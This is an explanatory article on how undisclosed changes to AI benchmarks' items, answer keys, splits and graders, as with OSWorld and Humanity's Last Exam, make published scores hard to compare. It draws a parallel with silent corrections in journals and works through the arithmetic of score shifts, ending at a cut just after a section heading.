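# Undisclosed revisions to AI benchmarks and the comparability of reported scores

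## What a benchmark score depends on, and what a stealth correction is

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, with a method for marking the answers, that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and other people compare scores from different papers to see which model is better or how fast the field is progressing. People who compare scores this way assume that everyone who reports a score under the same benchmark name ran the same test.

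Some benchmark questions turn out to be ambiguous, and some stored answers turn out to be wrong. The benchmark's maintainers may fix these after the first scores have been published. If they keep the same name and don't announce the change, readers can't know that scores from before and after the fix come from different tests. Scientific journals have a similar problem with articles that are changed without notice after publication. Researchers call such a change a stealth correction and have been collecting cases since 2024.

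### The parts of a benchmark

An item is one question or task. In a mathematics benchmark it may be a word problem; in a programming benchmark it may be a piece of faulty software that the model has to repair. Each item has an entry in the answer key, which is the stored correct answer or, for a programming task, the set of tests that the repaired software must pass. (Calling a set of tests a "key" sounds odd, but it does the same job and can be wrong in the same way. A test that demands behaviour the task description never mentioned will fail a perfectly good repair.)

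Maintainers usually divide a benchmark's items into named parts called splits. Developers may train their models on the training split. Anyone can run the public test split, but the maintainers keep another test split private so that its answers do not leak into training data. Each score applies to one split, so readers cannot tell which split was used if a paper gives only the benchmark's name.

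A harness and a grader turn a benchmark's items into marks. The harness is the software that gives the model the items, tools and limits (a web browser and twenty minutes, say) and collects its responses. The grader compares each response with the answer key. It can be a few lines of code that check whether two strings match, a person, or a second AI model with marking instructions. The harness and grader often come in the same package, but the harness affects the model's answers, while the grader affects only the marks they receive.

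A benchmark runs in an environment, meaning the operating system, the software packages and any websites or databases that a task touches. The environment can change without anyone editing the benchmark. This is called drift, and it makes scores harder to compare. For example, if an item requires the model to find a price on a live shopping site and the shop redesigns its pages, the item becomes harder or easier.

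The usual score is the share of items that the grader marks correct. Number the items from 1 to N, write rᵢ for the model's response to item i and kᵢ for the entry in the key, and let g be the grader, which returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Then:

score = (1/N) × [g(r₁, k₁) + g(r₂, k₂) + … + g(r_N, k_N)]

In this formula, the model affects the score only through its responses. The number of items, the key and the grader are part of the benchmark, so a maintainer who changes any of them can change the score of an unchanged model. Rewording an item can change the score by changing the responses, because the model now answers a different question. Some benchmarks give partial credit or average several attempts at each item, which complicates the arithmetic, but the score still depends on the same things.

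### One item, two scores

A hypothetical benchmark contains 200 arithmetic problems. Item 17 reads: "A train leaves at 22:40 and arrives at 01:15 the next morning. How many minutes does the journey take?" The correct answer is 155, with 80 minutes before midnight and 75 after, but the answer key mistakenly lists 145.

A model answers 155. The grader compares 155 with 145, finds no match and returns 0. If the model's responses match the key on 150 of the other 199 items, its score is 150/200, or 75.0%. A few months later a user points out the mistake, and the maintainer replaces 145 with 155 in the file and uploads it to the same address. The same response now gets 1, and the model's score is 151/200, or 75.5%.

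Suppose one laboratory ran its model before the fix and published 75.0%, and a second laboratory ran a different model after the fix and published 75.5%. Suppose also that the two models gave identical answers to all 200 items. A reader comparing the two papers would wrongly conclude that the second model is slightly better.

The maintainer also cannot correct the old scores by telling everyone to add half a point. Fixing the key raises the first model's score, but it takes a mark away from a model that had answered 145, perhaps because the faulty key was in its training data.

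The correction was an improvement, since 75.5% more accurately measures what the first model can do. The problem is that the two laboratories used different keys and readers had no way to know.

### Stealth corrections in scientific journals

In March 2024 René Aquarius, a neurosurgery researcher at Radboud University Medical Center in Nijmegen, noticed overlapping patterns in a figure in a 2016 paper on the blood-brain barrier, published in Elsevier's journal *Neuroscience Letters*. Aquarius described the problem on PubPeer, a website where scientists comment on published papers, and one of the paper's authors replied that they were checking the original data. A month later, Aquarius found a new figure on the journal's site and no sign that it had replaced another. Aquarius complained on PubPeer and to Elsevier, and in July the journal published a corrigendum, a formal notice correcting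 an error by the authors. Retraction Watch, a news site that covers corrections and retractions, reported the case in *‘Stealth corrections’*.

Elsevier's rules do not allow changing an article without notice. Its *Article Correction, Retraction and Removal Policy* says that any correction to the scientific record will come through "a notice that will be permanently linked to the article", and that an official archive will keep every version. When Retraction Watch asked about the silent changes, a spokesperson answered, "We do not correct articles without a formal notice". The *Neuroscience Letters* paper had no such notice until July, so anyone who opened it in May read an altered article without knowing it.

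Aquarius and colleagues then looked for more cases. *The existence of stealth corrections in scientific literature* (Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues, 2024) defines a stealth correction as at least one temporary or permanent change to a scientific article after publication, with no correction note or other indication of the change. They collected cases they had found themselves and cases that other "sleuths" (people, mostly unpaid, who look for errors and fraud in published research) had reported on PubPeer or social media. They also searched PubPeer for phrases such as "no erratum", "no corrigendum" and "stealth".

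The result was a list of 131 articles, published between 2005 and 2024. The cases came from ten publishers, according to Physics World's *Seen a paper changed without notification?*, and in 92 of them the change affected the content, meaning the figures, data or text. The other 39 fell into three groups:

- author information, such as an added author or a vanished affiliation
- the record of the editorial process, such as the name of the editor or the date of acceptance
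- additional information, such as statements on ethics, funding or conflicts of interest

Journals did not reliably issue a proper notice after a stealth correction was exposed. Physics World reported that, after the researchers began drawing attention to the cases, journals officially corrected five of the 131 papers and issued expressions of concern for nine. They retracted 11 and restored 17 to their original form.

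*Stealth corrections are still a threat to scientific integrity* (Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues, 2026), an update the group published in February 2026, adds 32 cases, bringing the total to 163. In three of the new cases, images in Elsevier journals were again silently replaced, and the journals retracted the articles only four to twelve months after someone had noticed the switch. In three others, the Association for Computing Machinery, a learned society that publishes conference papers, altered the introductions to conference proceedings, removing references to papers whose peer review it had declared compromised.

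These numbers don't show how often stealth corrections happen. Aquarius and colleagues warn that the update probably shows only "chance findings by science sleuths", since only someone who has seen both the old and new versions of an article can spot a silent change. In *Study shows stealth corrections in scientific articles*, a news item from the hospital Radboudumc, Aquarius said, "We don't know how often this happens because it's done secretly".

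The make-up of the two lists supports the warning. One journal, the *Journal of the Balkan Union of Oncology*, accounts for 76 of the first 131 cases. Of the 32 additions, 19 come from one publisher, MDPI, and 16 of those entered the records in a single month. Changes of content make up 70% of the first list but only 25% of the additions. This drop reflects where a few dedicated people were looking and should not be read as a change in what publishers do.

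One later study does give a rate, though from a small number of corrections. Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues (2025), in *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*, checked 608 papers on brain injury after a type of stroke and reported the faulty images to the journals. By July 2025 their reports had led to 46 corrections, one of which (about 2%) began as a silent replacement. This figure does not show how common stealth corrections are in general, because it covers one narrow field, the editors knew that a named researcher was watching the paper, and it leaves out every change that a journal made without an outside complaint.

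### Which changes need a notice

MDPI disputed part of the study, and its objection matters for benchmarks too. The publisher told Retraction Watch that it broadly agreed with the researchers and had started issuing public "minor correction" notices. But it disagreed about cases where its journals had moved articles out of a special issue (a themed collection under a guest editor), arguing that such a move does not affect the scientific record and so needs no notice.

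Moving the articles out of their special issues changed a statistic about the collection without changing the articles' text. In all 16 special-issue cases in the 2026 update, the guest editor was also an author of the article. The Directory of Open Access Journals, an index that many open-access journals want to be in, can drop a journal if guest editors have co-authored more than 25% of the articles in a special issue, and removing such an article lowers that percentage. Aquarius and colleagues interpret the moves as a way to get under the limit retroactively. They also report finding no recent cases at MDPI, which they call encouraging.

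A benchmark score also depends on which items are in the test split. If a maintainer moves thirty hard items from the test split to the training split, every score on the test split will change, even though the maintainer has not edited any item. Whether or not MDPI's argument holds for journals, it cannot work for benchmarks, and a definition of a silent revision has to include changes to the splits.

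At the other end are changes that seem too small to need a notice. Julia Rohrer, a psychologist at Leipzig University, told Retraction Watch that silent fixes of harmless errors are fine, and that a missing middle initial had been added to one of Rohrer's own papers that way. The US National Academies took more care over small errors. In November 2026 they held back a report on corrections and retractions because some of its references gave authors' first names wrongly, and they explained the delay publicly in *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026).

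Most of the silent changes in the 2024 list are more significant. Tom Heyman, a methodologist at Leiden University who has studied public correction notices in psychology, told Retraction Watch that silent changes to content often look important, while public notices regularly describe minor ones. Part of this difference may come from how the cases were found, since a sleuth is far more likely to notice a new figure than a change in punctuation.

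For benchmarks, it is easier to tell which corrections matter. A change to what the model reads, which items count or how the grader marks them can change a score, even if it usually does not, whereas a spelling correction in the documentation cannot.

### Undisclosed revisions and four degrees of disclosure

An undisclosed revision is a change that a maintainer makes to a benchmark's items, answer key, split or grader after someone has reported results, without announcing it to users. The definition excludes edits made before the first reported result because there are no earlier scores to compare against. It also excludes harness changes, because whoever runs the benchmark often chooses the harness and is then responsible for reporting it. Drift is excluded because nobody made the change. The maintainer's motives don't matter, since an honest repair affects a comparison in the same way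 as a convenient one.

An entry in an edit history does not count as an announcement here. Many benchmarks are kept in public code repositories, which store every edit, so a determined user can often reconstruct what happened. But someone who does not already suspect a change has no reason to look.

Maintainers who do announce a change can do so more or less usefully. Four degrees cover the range.

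| Degree of disclosure | What the maintainer does | What a later reader can find out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unannounced | Edits the benchmark under the same name and at the same address, and tells nobody | Nothing, without an old copy or a search through the edit history |
| 2. Announced in place | Makes the same edit and publishes a note about it, but overwrites the old files | That older scores may come from a different test |
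| 3. Versioned | Gives the revised benchmark a new version number and keeps the old version available | Which test a score came from, if the paper gives the number |
| 4. Bridged | Issues a new version, keeps the old one, and runs the same models on both | How far the revision moved the scores of those models |

The first two degrees are both in-place revisions, and they differ less than they seem to. Suppose the maintainer of the arithmetic benchmark posts a note on 1 June about the new key for item 17. A paper published on 20 June may report a run from April or from the week before, so readers can't tell which key applied unless the paper gives the date of the run or identifies the file used. A version number in the paper would also tell them which key applied.

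The fourth degree adds a bridging run, in which someone tests the same models on the old and new versions and publishes both sets of scores, so readers can see how much the revision changed them. A rough counterpart in journals is the corrigendum, which Elsevier's policy reserves for errors that leave an article's findings intact. Publishing one therefore implies a judgement about how much the error mattered, whereas a bridging run measures the effect.

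The harm from the first two degrees is less obvious than the comparison with journals suggests. A silently altered article differs from the version first published, but two benchmark scores may both be correct, each for the version of the test that produced it. Do unannounced and in-place revisions make scores from different papers incomparable, and if so, does that mislead readers in the way a silently altered article does?

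## Finding out whether a benchmark has been changed

Anyone comparing two published scores first has to find out whether the benchmark changed between the two runs. Checking can take anywhere from a minute to several days, depending on the method. It makes sense to start with the quick checks, but each of them misses some kinds of change, so if one finds no change, that is only weak evidence that the benchmark stayed the same.

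### Papers, preprints and edit histories

The quickest check is to compare the number of items that the two papers report. If one paper used 3,000 questions and the other 2,500, they did not run the same test. Papers often leave the number out, but a reader can sometimes work it out from the score. In the 200-item arithmetic example, each item is worth half a point, so a score of 75.2% cannot come from a single run on all 200 items. (This fails if the grader gives partial credit or if the paper reports an average of several runs.)

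An equal number of items is weak evidence that a benchmark is unchanged, because the count stays the same when a maintainer corrects an answer, rewords a question, or replaces forty items with forty others. Counts can also differ between papers that used identical files. OSWorld, a benchmark in which models carry out tasks on a virtual computer, has 369 tasks, but eight of them use Google Drive and may fail to start. The maintainers accept results on all 369 tasks or on the other 361, according to the project page of *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

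Many benchmarks also have a preprint, a paper that researchers post online without waiting for a journal. Preprint servers usually keep every version with its date, so a reader can go through the abstracts in order in a few minutes. A link without a version number normally opens the newest version, so a reader who follows a citation from an early paper may see a description that differs from the test that paper ran. Maintainers can also edit the data without updating the preprint.

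The next places to look are the dataset card, which is the description page on the site that hosts the data, and the commit history of the code repository. A commit is a saved batch of edits with a date and an identifier. The reader looks for commits made between the two runs that changed the items, the answer key or the grader. This takes about an hour for a tidy repository and much longer for a busy one.

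A commit history shows what was in the repository on a given day, but a laboratory may have run something else. *Rewarding Success as Risk*, an audit from November 2026, examines a changed grader in VLA-Arena, a safety leaderboard (a public ranking of models by score) for models that control robots. The repository had a new grader, while the latest package on PyPI, the usual download site for Python software, still contained the same files as the older release. Two laboratories could have installed VLA-Arena in the same week and used different graders.

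The audit's list of versions also shows two ways a commit history can mislead. Its dates are author dates, which record when a programmer wrote an edit, and users may have received the edit later. The new grader was added through a "squash merge", in which a maintainer combines a series of edits into a single commit. That makes the change easy to find, but the main history no longer shows the individual steps.

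### Comparing the files

A hash is a short string that a program computes from the contents of a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash, so two copies with the same SHA-256 hash (a widely used kind) are identical for all practical purposes. Computing a hash takes seconds, but to check whether a benchmark file has changed, the reader also needs an old copy of it or a hash that somebody published when the old version was in use.

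Two files with different hashes can contain the same test, because saving the questions in another order changes the hash. A mismatch is therefore a reason to compare the items one by one.

To compare the old and new copies, the reader matches items by their identifiers, or by their text if the maintainers have renumbered them. Some items will appear only in the old copy and some only in the new one. For items in both, the reader checks whether the question, the stored answer or the split has changed. Pictures and attached files need to be compared too. A program can make most of these comparisons, but a person still has to judge whether rewording a question changes its meaning.

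The grader needs a separate comparison because its code can change while the task files stay identical. OSWorld's original release had 134 evaluation functions (code that checks whether a task succeeded) for 369 tasks, so some functions are used for more than one task. Editing a shared function can change the marking of every task that uses it. In *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains OSWorld, describes a large round of repairs, including an edit to a function that reads the page in the open browser tab.

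A benchmark's files may also be in more than one place. OSWorld's code and task descriptions are on GitHub, but during those repairs XLANG Lab moved the starting files and the expected results from Google Drive to Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. Someone who checks only the GitHub history would miss a correction to an expected result.

Comparing files cannot detect drift, because nobody has edited them. For example, one OSWorld task depended on a button for exporting results from speedtest.net, and the website removed the button.

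### Web archives and private test sets

Web archives keep dated copies of web pages. They are the best source for what maintainers told users at a particular time, because a maintainer can add or remove a notice later. They are slow to use because the reader has to open the copies one at a time, and they may have nothing from the months that matter. They also rarely hold large data files or pages behind a login. The date on which the archive stored the copy is more reliable than the date beside a search result, which can be older than the text on the page.

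Most of these checks do not work when the test set is private, because outsiders cannot compare its items across versions and the history of the public code may not show edits to the data.

Some maintainers publish the questions, keep the answers private and mark the responses that users upload. A user can check for changes to such a benchmark by keeping a file of responses and uploading it again later. Suppose a file with 1,000 responses scored 71.2% in March and scores 71.6% in October. The responses are the same, so the maintainer must have changed the key, the grader or the set of items that count. The net gain is four correct answers, but the revision may have turned ten wrong answers into right ones and six right ones into wrong ones. If the gains and losses cancel out, the score stays the same and the user can't detect the revision this way.

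If the questions are private, outsiders depend on what the maintainers tell them. Running the same model again gives only weak evidence of a change to the benchmark, because a model's responses vary from run to run and its developer may have updated it under the same name. Maintainers can publish a hash of the hidden file, and a new hash would show that the file had changed without revealing any questions.

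### OSWorld

OSWorld appeared in April 2024. Each task gives a model an instruction, such as duplicating two slides in a presentation, and a virtual machine running Ubuntu, a version of Linux. When the model finishes, the grader checks the state of the machine.

Over the next fifteen months, companies and research groups reported about 300 problems to XLANG Lab. About ten people spent roughly two months on repairs, and on 28 July 2025 the lab announced the repaired benchmark as OSWorld-Verified. It called this an "in-place upgrade", meaning that the code and data stayed at the same addresses. The lab published a spreadsheet of the fixes and told users of the latest version to compare their scores with the new results.

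XLANG Lab had good reasons to change the test. Parts of it no longer worked because shopping sites had begun to block automated visitors, the dates in booking tasks had passed, and web pages had changed their layout. Other faults had been there from the start. One task asked for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, and a model could reasonably either double-space the empty line between them or leave it alone. The lab decided the grader should accept both.

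XLANG Lab also argued that leaving repairs to users had already made scores incomparable. According to the lab, people who found a broken task had little reason to report it, and some fixed their own copy or altered tasks to get higher scores. The lab therefore set up a public platform where it runs other people's systems itself. If its account is right, two papers from before July 2025 may have used different tests even if the official files had not changed.

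Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, reviewed the benchmark after the upgrade and found that the maintainers had changed about another 10% of the task instructions since July. If the old errors had made tasks impossible or needlessly hard, fixing them would make models appear to improve over time when they had not. Epoch AI praised the effort to correct errors but criticised the continual editing as "highly atypical" for a benchmark not presented as a live one.

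The two organisations describe the July upgrade differently. XLANG Lab wrote that it had mainly changed the graders, to keep scores continuous, and had reworded tasks only when necessary. According to Epoch AI, the upgrade changed most of the instructions and most of the evaluation functions. Both accounts might be right if most tasks needed some clarification. Comparing the old and new files item by item would show whether that is the case.

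Changing the graders breaks continuity with earlier scores. Many of the repairs made the grader more lenient, for example by accepting a wider range of colours or several correct versions of a spreadsheet, so a model that behaves exactly as before can pass a task it used to fail. Some of the reworded instructions made tasks stricter by ruling out solutions that a model might otherwise have tried.

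XLANG Lab's own announcement compares results across the two versions. The lab reported a score of 60.76% for the best system on the repaired tasks, compared this with a human success rate of about 72%, and concluded that the system had reached 84.4% of human capability. But the human figure came from the original study, which used the unrepaired tasks. If ambiguous or broken tasks lowered those people's scores, they would do better on the repaired test, and the system would be further behind them.

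Epoch AI also found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks even after the upgrade, which gives the maintainers a reason to keep editing. It found that about 10% of the tasks rely on live data from the internet, so those tasks can change even if their files stay the same. XLANG Lab has added a field to the task files that marks tasks whose environment may change. But the lab could have kept the old files under a separate version name for the roughly 90% of tasks that don't rely on live data.

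The new name did not solve the problem either. Epoch AI noted that even recent references still called the benchmark "OSWorld". A score reported under this name may come from the tasks of April 2024, those of July 2025 or a later version. The official results table helps only a little more. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of that table, had a column for the date of each result but none for the task version. A reader can match a date against the commit history, but has to assume that the run used the newest files and took place close to the listed date.

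It is less clear how far XLANG Lab announced the edits it made after July 2025. The notices at the top of the project page cover the July upgrade and the release of OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026, but not the edits between them. The commit history will contain those edits, but a commit is not an announcement. The edits were undisclosed revisions unless XLANG Lab described them on the repository's front page or in its release notes, in which case they were announced but few people noticed.

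### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of very hard academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. The number of questions changed twice within a few months. The preprint *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presented the benchmark in January 2025 with 3,000 questions. A later abstract gives 2,700. By its eighth version, which was online in September 2025, the preprint gave 2,500, as does the *Nature* article *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, published in January 2026.

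A reader who looks at only one page could easily miss part of the revision history. Scale's website still has an early abstract that gives the count as 3,000 questions. The leaderboard page omits that count and describes a review that produced 2,700 public questions and then a final set of 2,500.

The organisers disclosed the changes. In early 2025 they offered rewards for finding serious errors in an "improved beta" of the benchmark, and Scale AI told contributors in *Humanity's Last Exam Community Feedback Expansion* that the cleaning had been planned since the launch. That programme ended on 21 March. On 3 April a notice on the leaderboard gave the final count and explained the changes. The notice is still there in Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*.

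The organisers removed questions that had confirmed errors or whose answers were easy to find on the web. To find the searchable questions, they looked for ones that a model got right only with a search tool, then checked each by hand. They replaced some of the removed questions with others from a reserve.

The fall from 2,700 to 2,500 questions understates how much of the test changed, because the organisers also replaced some questions. If they added 100, for example, they must have removed 300, and the two versions share only 2,400. The notice does not give the number of replacements, so a reader has to compare the files to find out.

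Scale reported that the models on the leaderboard scored about the same on both versions, but a model that can search the web may well do worse on the final version. The organisers removed some questions because a search tool had helped to answer them.

Scale also kept the first leaderboard, moving it to a "Legacy" section and renaming it *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)*, the name it still has on Scale Labs' site. The new name separates the two sets of results there, but it doesn't change papers that were already published. A paper from February 2025 will call its test Humanity's Last Exam, since nobody was using the name "HLE-preview" yet.

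Each question in a 2,500-question benchmark is worth 0.04 percentage points, so the score from a single run must be a multiple of 0.04. On 24 November 2026, 53 of the 55 scores on the leaderboard were multiples of 0.04. The exceptions were 46.50% and 24.37%.

The leaderboard also gives a margin of error for each score, from which a reader can estimate the number of questions. If p is the score as a fraction, w the 95% margin and N the number of questions, the usual formula gives:

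N ≈ 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / w²

For the score of 24.37%, with a margin of 1.81 points, N is about 2,160. This model probably answered only the text questions, since about 14% of HLE's questions need a picture and about 2,150 do not. For the score of 46.50%, with a margin of 2.00 points, N is about 2,390, perhaps because some of the model's responses were missing. These estimates come from rounded figures, but they suggest that even scores on one leaderboard do not all cover the same items.

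Old copies of the leaderboard show a smaller change. A copy of Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard last updated on 7 August 2025 lists two scores, 9.04% and 7.24%, that had disappeared by November 2026. The second has an obviously mistaken margin of 76 points. The notices at the top of the page do not mention the removal. It changed the published results, not the test, and may only have corrected mistakes, but a reader could not have found it without the old copy.

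The organisers chose a separate name, HLE-Rolling, for later corrections. The preprint's eighth version describes it as a forthcoming, regularly updated offshoot of the benchmark. Scale's leaderboard now has a notice dated 17 September 2026 about the release of "the September 17 version". That may not be when HLE-Rolling began, because according to the same notice people had been cleaning up the dataset for the past year.

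HLE-Rolling also replaces some easy questions with harder ones from the private set, so it is a different test from the original HLE. The separate name keeps its scores from being confused with scores on the original. But because HLE-Rolling keeps changing, a paper that reports a score on it also needs to give the version's date.

People outside the project have also revised HLE. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in July 2025 that about 30% of HLE's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) is an attempt to check and repair the questions under a new name, with a separate set for those still in dispute. The word "Verified" can confuse readers, because OSWorld-Verified is the maintainers' replacement for the old test at the same address, whereas HLE-Verified is an outside project that leaves the original unchanged.

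### Silent changes and unread notices

The maintainers' own pages are enough to place most of these revisions on the four degrees of disclosure.

| Revision | What the maintainers' pages show | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, July 2025 | A dated notice and a list of fixes, with the new files at the old address | 2, announced in place |
| OSWorld, later edits to instructions | No notice on the project page | 1, unannounced, or 2 if the repository has a notice |
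| HLE, April 2025 | A dated notice, a renamed leaderboard for the old scores and one sentence on how scores compare | 3, versioned, if the old questions are still available; otherwise 2 |
| HLE-Rolling, September 2026 | A separate name and a dated version, alongside the original | 3, versioned, provided that each dated version stays available |

None of them reaches the fourth degree. The April 2025 revision of HLE comes closest, because the organisers compared models on both versions, but their notice summarises the result in one sentence without giving the scores. VLA-Arena is not in the table because the audit's list of versions shows that the grader changed but not whether the maintainers told anyone.

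It is harder to prove that a change went undisclosed for a benchmark than for a journal article. A journal should attach a correction notice to the article, so anyone comparing the old and new versions knows where to look for one. A benchmark's maintainers may announce a change on the project page, the dataset card, the repository's front page or a blog. Someone who wants to show that they didn't announce it has to check all of these as they stood at the time of the change, because a notice missing from one may have appeared on another.

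XLANG Lab announced the July 2025 upgrade of OSWorld prominently and in detail, but people kept using the old name. The announcement therefore hardly helps readers of their papers.

These cases cannot show how common unannounced revisions are. OSWorld and HLE are well-known benchmarks with many users who look for mistakes, and outsiders can see their edits because the files are public. The closest thing to evidence on frequency is Epoch AI's remark that continual editing is unusual, which is an informed opinion rather than a count. For a proper estimate, a researcher would need to take a random sample of benchmarks, compare each one's current files with those from the time of its first published score, and look for a notice of every difference. Private test sets would have to be excluded unless their maintainers agreed to open the files.

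## Calculating how far a revision can move a score

Comparing the old and new files of a benchmark shows how many items changed. That number limits how far the revision can have moved any model's score, and sometimes the limit is small enough to show that a comparison is safe.

### Corrected keys

Take a benchmark with n items and a model whose responses somebody has saved. The maintainer corrects the key or the grader for k of the items. The other n − k items keep their marks, because neither the responses nor the marking has changed. Among the k items, suppose that g responses go from wrong to right and l go from right to wrong. (Here g is a count, not the grader.) Then:

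change in score = (g − l)/n

Since g and l together cannot exceed k, the score can rise or fall by at most k/n. It moves that far only if the mark on every changed item flips in the same direction.

For a small revision, it may be enough to calculate the most a score could have changed. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests language models on Australian clinical policy, has 142 items. In October 2026 its maintainers corrected the answer key for one item and rescored the saved replies without rerunning any model. If every item counts equally, no score can have moved by more than 1/142, or about 0.7 percentage points.

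For a large revision, the limit is often far above the actual shift in scores. A new release of τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, changed the marking criteria for 14 of its 50 airline tasks, so the limit was 28 points. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) regraded 800 saved conversations under the new criteria. Only 77 marks changed, some up and some down, and the models' scores shifted by −7 to +2.5 points.

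Gains and losses can also nearly cancel out. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, rescored image classifiers on 4,767 pictures, replacing the benchmark's labels with the objects that human annotators found. The best model's score rose from 64.3% to 65.3%. It gained marks on about 440 pictures (26% of those it originally got wrong) and lost them on about 400 (13% of those it originally got right).

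If a revision only adds acceptable answers, l is zero and no score can fall. When Guo kept the original labels and also accepted the annotators' labels, the same model's score rose by 8 points, on a slightly larger set of pictures.

The formula for g and l assumes that the responses stay fixed. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of benchmarks in which models apply written rules, separates corrections that allow rescoring from changes that need new responses. For example, one airline baggage task did not say which allocation of bags was preferable. Telling the model to find the cheapest one would change the task, so it would need new responses.

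### A three-point lead that is really a deficit

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and model A gets 700 of them right, for a score of 70.0%. The maintainer then corrects 60 keys. Under the old key A was right on 10 of those 60 items, and under the new key it is right on 45. Its total rises by 35 to 735, or 73.5%. (If each correction replaced one answer with a different one, all ten of the old matches became wrong, so g is 45 and l is 10.)

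A's developer published the 70.0% before the correction. Another laboratory now runs model B on the new version and publishes 73.0%. Anyone who puts the two papers side by side sees B leading by three points. That gap has two parts:

B new − A old = (B new − A new) + (A new − A old)

73.0 − 70.0 = (73.0 − 73.5) + (73.5 − 70.0) = −0.5 + 3.5

On the new version, B scores half a point below A. The other 3.5 points of the gap between the reported scores come from the change in A's score between versions.

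The comparison could also use the old version, but that would require B's score under the old key. The gap might then differ, because B may have matched more or fewer of the faulty answers. The new version is better here because its key is correct.

### Removed and replaced items

Maintainers sometimes delete a faulty item instead of repairing it. Let p be the model's old score as a fraction, r the number of removed items and a the model's accuracy on those items. The model had pn right answers and loses ar of them, while n − r items remain:

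new score = (pn − ar)/(n − r)

Subtracting the old score gives a change of r(p − a)/(n − r). The score rises if the model did worse on the removed items than on the whole test, and falls if it did better. If it did equally well on both, the score stays the same no matter how many items are removed.

If the maintainer had deleted the 60 items in the example, A would have scored (700 − 10)/940, or 73.4%, almost the same as after the correction. Someone who doesn't know how A did on those items can still calculate that its new score would be between 68.1%, if it had got them all right, and 74.5%, if it had got none right.

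Removing questions also changes the mix of subjects. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compares 15 models on English questions, and 29.5% of model pairs swap places between the science questions and the art and sports questions. Deleting science questions could therefore change a ranking even if every deleted question was sound.

If the maintainer adds s new items and the model gets a fraction b of them right, the new score is (pn − ar + bs)/(n − r + s). A reader can calculate a from old results but not b, because the model never answered the new items. The April 2025 revision of Humanity's Last Exam has this problem because it replaced some questions as well as removing others.

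### Comparing the shift with sampling error

Scores are uncertain even when nobody revises the test. The items are a sample of the questions that the benchmark's makers might have written, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. For independent items marked right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error, the usual measure of this uncertainty, as:

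standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A 95% margin is 1.96 times as large. For A's 70.0% on 1,000 items, the standard error is 1.4 points and the margin 2.8.

This margin does not account for revisions. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The standard error above describes uncertainty about the wider population. Correcting the answer key changes the score on the fixed questions, and anyone with the saved responses can calculate that change exactly.

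The table compares the largest possible shift with the margin for a model that scores 70%.

| Items | Changed keys | Largest possible shift (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| 142 | 1 | 0.7 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 600 | 6.0 | 0.9 |

Five corrected keys in 5,000 are negligible for almost any purpose. At a score of 70%, the largest possible shift exceeds the margin of error at about 28 changed keys in 1,000, or 90 in 10,000. But the reported gap between scores matters more than the margin. Ten changed keys in 1,000 are well within the margin and could still account for all of a one-point lead.

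The last two rows show why a larger test does not solve the problem. Ten times as many items cut the sampling error to about a third. But if the same people write and check the extra items in the same way, about the same share of the keys will be wrong. Call that share f. The shift is then:

change in score = f × (accuracy on the changed items under the new key − accuracy under the old key)

This formula does not include the number of items, so the shift for model A is 0.06 × (45/60 − 10/60), or 3.5 points, whether the test has 1,000 items or 10,000. Multiplying by f also explains how eight models could gain 30 to 40 points on the faulty items that *HLE-Verified* repaired but only 7 to 10 points overall.

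A larger test can make the mistake more convincing. With 1,000 items, B's three-point lead has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points, so a careful reader would doubt it. With 10,000 items and the same percentages, the margin is about 1.3 points, and the lead looks secure even though B is actually behind.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports a similar effect for a different source of error, the choice of prompt and the AI model that does the marking. Adding items does not reduce that error, so in simulations ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number of items grew.

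A larger test reduces the effect of a revision if the fault is confined to a fixed number of items, for example because one contributor wrote 60 incorrect answer keys. Correcting those 60 keys can move a score by up to 6 percentage points on a 1,000-item test, but by up to 0.6 points on a 10,000-item test.

### Item-by-item results detect a shift better than totals

Suppose A's two scores, 70.0% and 73.5%, appear in separate papers, and neither paper mentions a revision. A reader who has only the totals must treat them as independent measurements. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, about 2.0 points. The 3.5-point difference has a margin of error of 3.9 points, so it could be due to chance.

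With the mark for each item, the reader can subtract the old mark from the new one and work with the differences. This is a paired comparison. Miller's formula for paired scores, applied to gains and losses, gives almost exactly:

standard error = √(g + l − (g − l)²/n)/n

With 45 gains and 10 losses, the standard error is 0.7 points, so the margin is 1.4 points and the 3.5-point shift is clearly more than chance. Pairing works because an item that is hard in one list is also hard in the other, and subtracting one list's marks from the other's removes that shared difficulty. The individual marks also show where the change came from. If both papers graded the same saved responses, all 55 changed marks are on the 60 items with new keys.

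*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares unpaired scores to the results of two people who sat different years' exams, one of which may have been easier. Wang calculated that on HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 problems, a difference between two models must be about 11 points to be statistically significant with unpaired totals, and about 8 with paired results. Pairing results and also averaging repeated runs lowers this threshold to 2 to 4 points.

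Averaging over several runs reduces the effect of variation between them. Wang found that in paired comparisons this variation is usually larger than the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Regrading saved responses avoids it, whereas rerunning the model on the new version mixes it with the effect of the revision.

### Why some models gain more than others

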